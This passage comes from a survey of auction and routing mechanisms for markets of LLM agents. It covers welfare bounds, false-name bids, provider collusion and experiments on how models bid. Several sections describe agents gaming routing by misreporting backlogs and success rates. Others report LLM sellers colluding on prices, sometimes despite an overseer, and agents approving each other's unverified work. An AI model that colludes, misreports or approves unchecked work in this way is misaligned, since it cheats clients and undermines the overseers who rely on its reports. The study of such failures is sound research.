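| One controller, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

On News Market, the best version came close to the large model at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched the small model used alone and cost eight times as much. The active agents in News Market made a profit, and so did the platform in both markets.

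The results depended heavily on how the agents bid. The best program lowered its bids slightly after each win and raised them after each loss. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept underbidding as competition grew, and its markets did worse than a single small model. PPO did well on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, where the market determined when a solution needed more work. That market reached 74.8% accuracy with 0.28 revisions per problem, compared with 72.6% and 0.24 for a model prompted to make the same decision.

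These markets still relied on a central model, the assessor, which rated how useful each agent would be at each step. The agents based their bids on its scores. The assessor accounted for nearly half of the cost on News Market and about 95% on HotpotQA. Its instructions for News Market were to score the sales agent at 0 or 1 until the necessary facts were in place, so prices alone didn't determine the order of work. The market agents also learned over many tasks, while the single controllers had no training on them, which may explain part of the gap on News Market.

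None of the tests show whether agents gain by bidding honestly. Agents under the first-price rule had no reason to bid honestly, and under the other two rules the researchers fixed every bid at the agent's own estimate of its value. The researchers leave collusion and malicious bidding for later work.

### When is paying one's own bid good enough?

First-price auctions need no subsidy and leave an ordinary auctioneer little room to cheat. But agents bid below their true values, so the agent with the highest value sometimes loses. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, by Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, examines how much this reduces welfare when providers bid for the right to serve a request and then earn a reward for the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a request is its expected reward minus its cost.

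The general guarantee, as mentioned earlier, is about 63% of the best possible welfare. Trivedi and colleagues prove a better one for markets with a competitive floor. If at least two bidders always value a request at a fraction α or more of the average top value, their rivalry keeps the winning bid at that level or higher, and the winner must value the request at least that much. The auction also secures at least 63% of any welfare above the floor, so the guarantee becomes

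(1 − 1/e) + α/e

where e is about 2.718. With α at one half, it is 82%. Real competition is less reliable than this, and the guarantee shrinks when the floor sometimes fails. If two bidders reach 90% of the average top value on 90% of requests, the guarantee is no better than the general one. With four such bidders it is 74%, and with 16 it is 84%.

When bidders' values are independent, the loss can't exceed about 13.5%, but models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes their values correlated. Trivedi and colleagues also prove that this limit holds approximately if the values are nearly independent once everyone has seen the prompt. Seeing the prompt reduces the correlation because it reveals much of the difficulty that the models share.

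The researchers tested the theory on EmbedLLM, a collection of graded answers from 112 models to more than 30,000 prompts. In a simulated market with 110 of these models, first-price bidding reached 99.2% of the best possible welfare, and still reached 98.8% when they looked for an unfavourable equilibrium. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average performance on that type reached 89.4%, and using the single best model for everything reached 78.1%. The auction did better because specialist models could outbid the usual leader on the individual prompts that suited them.

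Small markets with one dominant model did worst. The table shows four markets at the unfavourable equilibrium. Each has four models, and the best possible welfare is nearly the same in all of them.

| Models in the market | Average gap between best and runner-up | How far the winner bids below its value | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four generalists with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
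| Two generalists, two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |
| One generalist, three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |

The pool's welfare falls only when agents lower their bids by different amounts, and a dominant model has the most room to lower its bid.

A platform can strengthen competition by screening out weak models or by entering a model of its own. If that model is worth half as much as the best one on average, the guarantee again rises to 82%. This works only if the platform announces its model's value truthfully and bids exactly that amount. But a platform that bids in its own auction has private costs, and Banchio and colleagues found that a seller with private costs may have a reason to cheat even in a first-price auction.

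The 99% figure applies to agents that have reached an equilibrium and know how their rivals' values are distributed for each type of prompt. The bidding programs that failed with two competitors in the translation market show that agents don't always reach one. The welfare measure also includes the platform's revenue, and Trivedi and colleagues assume that the client pays exactly what the answer is worth to it. A market can therefore be almost perfectly efficient while the client gains nothing.

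### Routing without prices

If the agents are willing to cooperate, they need neither an auctioneer nor prices. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, let each agent decide for itself whether to do a task or pass it to a neighbour. Each agent keeps track of its backlog, meaning the number of tasks waiting or in progress, and of its success rate on each type of task, and it tells its neighbours both numbers. Agent i scores neighbour j for a task as

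score = (backlog of i − backlog of j) + V × (success rate of j − success rate of i)

and forwards the task to the neighbour with the highest score if that score is above 1. Otherwise it does the task itself. V sets how much skill counts against waiting. At V = 80, a success rate that is 10 percentage points higher makes up for eight extra tasks in the backlog. A task can move at most three times, and no model has to spend tokens on deciding where it goes.

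Huang and colleagues tested groups of three agents on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. With one Qwen, one Mistral and one Llama model, DEALS answered 66.5% of questions correctly on average, compared with 57.8% for AgentNet, a decentralized system in which the models choose where to send each task. Skill mattered greatly in this group. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 44.3% when the agents considered only backlogs to 73.6% at V = 80, with Qwen giving about 99% of the final answers.

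DEALS also completed 4.7 to 22.7 times as many tasks per minute as AgentNet. Much of that difference probably has little to do with routing, because AgentNet handles one task at a time, while each DEALS agent can work on nine at once.

The agents in these tests had no interests of their own, and a selfish agent could exploit nearly every step. Suppose i has a backlog of 10 and a success rate of 60%, while j has a backlog of 6 and a success rate of 70%. The score is 4 + 8 = 12, so i forwards the task. If j reports a backlog of 20 instead, the score falls to −2 and i has to do the task itself. An agent could also ignore the rule and forward everything it receives, since nobody checks its decisions.

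Agents could also manipulate their success rates. They record these rates during a warm-up period, when the system checks the final answers and gives every agent that worked on a task credit for the result. An agent could do a trivial part of the work, return the rest to its queue and pass it on, and its success rate would still rise if another agent solved the problem. The rates stay fixed after the warm-up, so an agent could then switch to a cheaper model without losing any tasks.

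Paying agents for each completed task would give them a reason to accept work. But to attract tasks, they would then understate their backlogs instead of overstating them, and exaggerate their success rates. Clients would wait in longer queues and get worse answers.

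## Can agents still defeat a truthful auction?

Proofs that an auction is truthful assume that each agent uses one name and doesn't coordinate with the others. Neither assumption is safe in an open pool, where an agent may need only an email address to get a new name and agents can easily message one another.

### One client, two names

Suppose a hub sells two available slots at VCG prices, and serving them costs nothing. Client X values the pair at 10 and client Y values it at 8, but one slot alone is worthless to either of them. If both are honest, X wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

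Now Y enters under two names, Y1 and Y2, and each bids 9 for a single slot. Their bids total 18, so the hub gives each name a slot. Without Y1, the hub would have served X, for a total of 10. With Y1, the other bidders get 9, all from Y2. Y1 therefore pays 10 − 9 = 1, and so does Y2. Y gets both slots for 2 and gains 6, while welfare falls from 10 to 8.

Y couldn't have done this under one name, because a single bid of 18 for the pair would have won at a price of 10. Y pays less under two names because VCG, when it sets the price for each name, counts the other name's invented bid of 9 as a real benefit.

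False names can also lower the price for a client that would win under its own name. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a bidder that values each of two items at 7, against a rival that values the pair at 12. The bidder pays 12 if it uses one name, but only 10 if it uses two, because it then pays 5 for each item.

*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) includes an example of a false-name attack that hurts the attacker. The same thing would happen in the market above if a third client bid 12 for one slot. Only one of Y's names would win, and it would displace Y's other name, so Y would pay 9 for a slot it can't use.

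Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for bundles can rule out such gains and still always choose the best assignment. Suppose a rival values a pair of slots at 12, and two other clients each value one slot at 10. The two clients should win, and each would still have won by reporting any value above 2, so a truthful auction can't charge either of them more than about 2. It also can't charge a single client that values each slot at 10 more than about 4 for both, because that client could pose as the two and pay less. Now suppose the single client values each slot at only 5. It should lose to the rival, but it can report 10 per slot, get both for about 4 and gain about 6.

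Protecting an auction from false names can therefore reduce the welfare it guarantees. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, a false-name-proof auction for m items can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare. This limit is two thirds for two slots and 20% for nine. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents one such auction. It can miss the best assignment, but in simulations it did better than always selling everything as one bundle.

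### Why single requests are safer than workflows

VCG is safe from false names if a newcomer never adds more welfare to a large group of bidders than to a smaller group within it. Let U(S) be the highest total value the hub can reach with the bidders in group S. Yokoo and colleagues' condition is that

U(T ∪ N) − U(T) ≤ U(S ∪ N) − U(S)

for every group S, every larger group T that contains it, and any newcomers N. The example breaks this condition. If X is the only other bidder, Y1 adds nothing, because X's 10 beats Y1's 9. If Y2 is there too, Y1 raises the total from 10 to 18 and so adds 8. A winner pays its bid minus what it adds, which is why each name pays only 9 − 8 = 1.

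Requests that need one slot each meet the condition, because they compete for the same slots and each makes the others less valuable to the hub. This holds even if the slots differ in quality, so clients couldn't have gained from false names in the earlier matching of A, B and C to S1 and S2. A workflow that needs several slots at once can break the condition, because one small request may be useless to the hub until another arrives to fill the remaining slot.

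*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that a bidder's opportunity to cheat depends on the other bidders' combined values. X bids honestly, but its all-or-nothing bid lets Y profit. The hub could prevent this by accepting only bids for single slots, but X would then risk paying for one slot and losing the other. Diminishing returns for every client don't always prevent cheating either. In one of the paper's examples, a bidder cuts its payment from 3 to 2 by using two names, although no bidder needs items in combination. One rival's total value is capped, so the items it would want depend on which others it gets.

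Even when agents trade single slots, some truthful rules are vulnerable to false names. In the earlier three-client market under McAfee's rule, the provider with a cost of 3 received 4. If it also reports a cost of 12.90 under a second name, the proposed price becomes (3 + 12.90)/2 = 7.95, both worthwhile trades go ahead, and its profit rises from 1 to 4.95. Welfare also rises, from 7 to 11, but the provider has set its own price. *False-name-Proof Combinatorial Auction Mechanisms* (2010) lists double auctions and procurement auctions designed to resist false names.

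### When providers coordinate

Y1 and Y2 could also be two real clients, each with a value of 4 for one slot. If they agreed to bid 9 each, they would displace X and each gain 3. Yokoo and colleagues therefore treat false names as a restricted form of collusion, which is easier to arrange than collusion between real clients because one party can do it alone.

Providers can defeat a truthful auction by colluding. Suppose D, E and F can serve a request at costs of 4, 5 and 9. If all three report their true costs in a second-price auction, D wins, receives 5 and makes a profit of 1. If E agrees to report more than 9, D receives 9 and makes a profit of 5, and it can share the extra 4 with E.

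The second-price rule makes this agreement stable. E would have to report less than 4 to break it, and would then receive 4 for work that costs it 5. If the winner were paid its own bid, D would have to bid just under 9 to get the higher price. E could then bid slightly less than D and make a profit of almost 4, so the two would have more reason to distrust each other.

As with a padded cost report, the pool loses welfare only if the higher price drives the client away.

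### What protection costs an open pool

A fee for each name could deter Y, but it would have to be at least 3 per name in every auction, because Y gains 6 by using two names. X gains only 2 when it wins honestly, so that fee would drive X away too. A refundable deposit would cost honest agents less, but Y would also get its deposit back unless somebody proved that both names belong to Y.

Deposits against collusion also depend on detection. D and E's agreement is worth 4 per request. If the hub detects 5% of such agreements, the earlier formula for audit penalties requires the two to lose at least 76 when caught. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents colluded less when they forfeited deposits on detection.

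The hub could instead verify the owner behind each name. Agents without a verifiable owner would have to stay out, and everyone else would have to trust whoever does the checking. Verification also wouldn't help against D and E, because they really are separate companies.

Reserve prices limit the damage without requiring anyone to be identified. If the client announces that it will pay at most 6, D receives 6 instead of 9. But, like the price limits discussed earlier, this blocks worthwhile trades when every provider's cost is above the limit. On the client side, a minimum price of 4 per slot would make Y pay 8 for the pair and gain nothing. The hub would also have to turn away a client that values a slot at 3, even if the slot stayed empty.

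New competitors weaken collusion. If an honest provider with a cost of 6 joins, D receives at most 6, and the agreement is worth 1 instead of 4. Identity checks and large deposits guard against false names, but they also make joining harder, so they can protect colluding providers. Without any checks, the newcomer might be D under another name.

### How language models bid

These examples assume that agents recognise a profitable lie and otherwise tell the truth. LLM agents don't reliably do either. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about economic decisions. GPT-4 Turbo performed best, but it did no better than guessing when questions asked for the best reply to an opponent's action.

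Some later models bid almost perfectly. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions with three bidders that all used the same model and had private values between 0 and 49. The table shows the average distance from the theoretically best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The figures for people were reconstructed from published experiments.

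| Bidder | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Most of these models bid too little in second-price auctions, whereas people who make mistakes usually bid too much. By underbidding, the models risk losing an item that they value more than its price.

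Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, asked models for a short plan before each bid. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid just below the true value to keep a profit margin. This only lowers the chance of winning, because the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding low makes sense in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value in 66% of first-price auctions and 68% of second-price ones, so the payment rule made little difference to its plan.

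Models bid closer to their true values when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide whether to stay in. Gemma 3 27B bid an average of $5.30 below its value in sealed auctions and $0.30 below in ascending ones. In sealed auctions, briefly explaining that the bid decides who wins, not what the winner pays, cut the average error across four models from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking models to think about their opponents' bids raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

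The more capable models had almost no errors to correct. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by an average of $0.03. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had correctly calculated the best bid for a first-price auction, which is two thirds of the value when there are three bidders. The new wording didn't affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

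An interface that helps one model may also fail with another. In Shah and colleagues' ascending auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy at the start but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so it made no usable bids.

A pool that monitors only its assignments could miss bidding mistakes. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested two small Llama models in 30 VCG auctions each. The winner, whose true value was 90, bid exactly that in every auction with Llama 4 Scout but only once with Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The right agent won every time with both models because no rival's value was close, but a bid of 75 could have lost in a tighter contest.

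### Why a theorem doesn't find the bid

A truthfulness theorem compares the results of different reports, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose the best one. To do that, the agent has to understand the payment rule, know what winning is worth and try to maximise its owner's profit. A provider that misjudges its own chance of success, for example, can report honestly and still submit the wrong number.

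An agent may not learn much from its mistakes either. Suppose it values a slot at 30 but bids 25 against two honest rivals, whose values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 49. The low bid changes the result only when the higher rival bid is between 25 and 30, which happens in about 11% of auctions, and it reduces the agent's expected profit by only 7%. The agent may not notice its error after a modest number of auctions. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when models saw the results of earlier sealed auctions.

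*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG fails for LLM agents because their preferences can change with the prompt, while VCG's truthfulness theorem assumes that each agent has a single set of values. This is a serious problem if the agent's own preferences are the ones that count. If the agent acts for an owner, rewording its prompt doesn't change what the answer is worth to the owner, so an honest report of that value is still best, though the owner has to get the agent to submit it.

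The language model could estimate what the answer is worth, and an ordinary program could submit that estimate unchanged as the bid. This would prevent Claude Sonnet 5's mistake, but it wouldn't correct a bad estimate, and it works only if the auction is truthful.

Agents have no such simple rule in markets with continuous trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) simulated double auctions modelled on classic laboratory experiments. Prices and trades converged to the competitive level less well with LLM agents than with people.

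### Do LLM sellers collude?

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) placed LLM agents in a market where collusion could be profitable. Five sellers valued each unit at $80, five buyers valued it at $100, and the competitive price was $90. Each session had 30 rounds. The researchers varied whether sellers could message one another, whether an overseer read the messages, and whether a chief executive threatened to shut down sellers with low margins. The sellers in these tests used GPT-4.1.

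| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages led to more coordination and higher asking prices, but the sellers earned less because they made fewer sales. The profit figures are uncertain because their confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Since each sale creates $20 of welfare, sellers that hold out for a better price can hurt both themselves and the pool. The overseer lowered prices only when the sellers weren't under pressure from their own side, so an owner who tells an agent to protect its margin may undo the effect of monitoring.

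Agents can collude without exchanging messages. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes GPT-4 pricing agents that quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in wording moved those prices up or down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a difference in model size didn't prevent collusion, while telling agents to avoid it lowered prices. But in another experiment that Cahyono cites, telling agents not to collude was unreliable, and only an enforced rule worked.

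High prices aren't proof of collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that sellers in a cartel must threaten to answer undercutting with price cuts that make it unprofitable. Without such a threat, sellers may just be pricing badly.

Expelling one colluder may not end collusion. Cahyono studied pairs of agents that approved each other's work without the required evidence, which is more like collusion among the checkers in VeriLLM than price fixing. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy, which at first refused to approve unverified work. While the rewards for approval continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. A warning that named the violation, together with a penalty, cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate from 83% to 19%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's only from 100% to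 82%.

Some collusion can't be detected from any single agent's prices. Suppose two providers in a pay-as-bid auction each ask 4 half the time and 8 half the time. If they choose independently, the lower ask is 4 in three cases out of four, and the client pays 5 on average. If they always ask the same price, the client pays 6 on average, though each provider still asks 4 and 8 equally often. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) shows that tests of one agent's prices miss this, and warns that agents built on the same model might coordinate without communicating. A hub has to compare agents' bids with one another to detect it. The hub also has to know which names to group together, and in the paper's data, grouping them raised measured market concentration by 247.5%.
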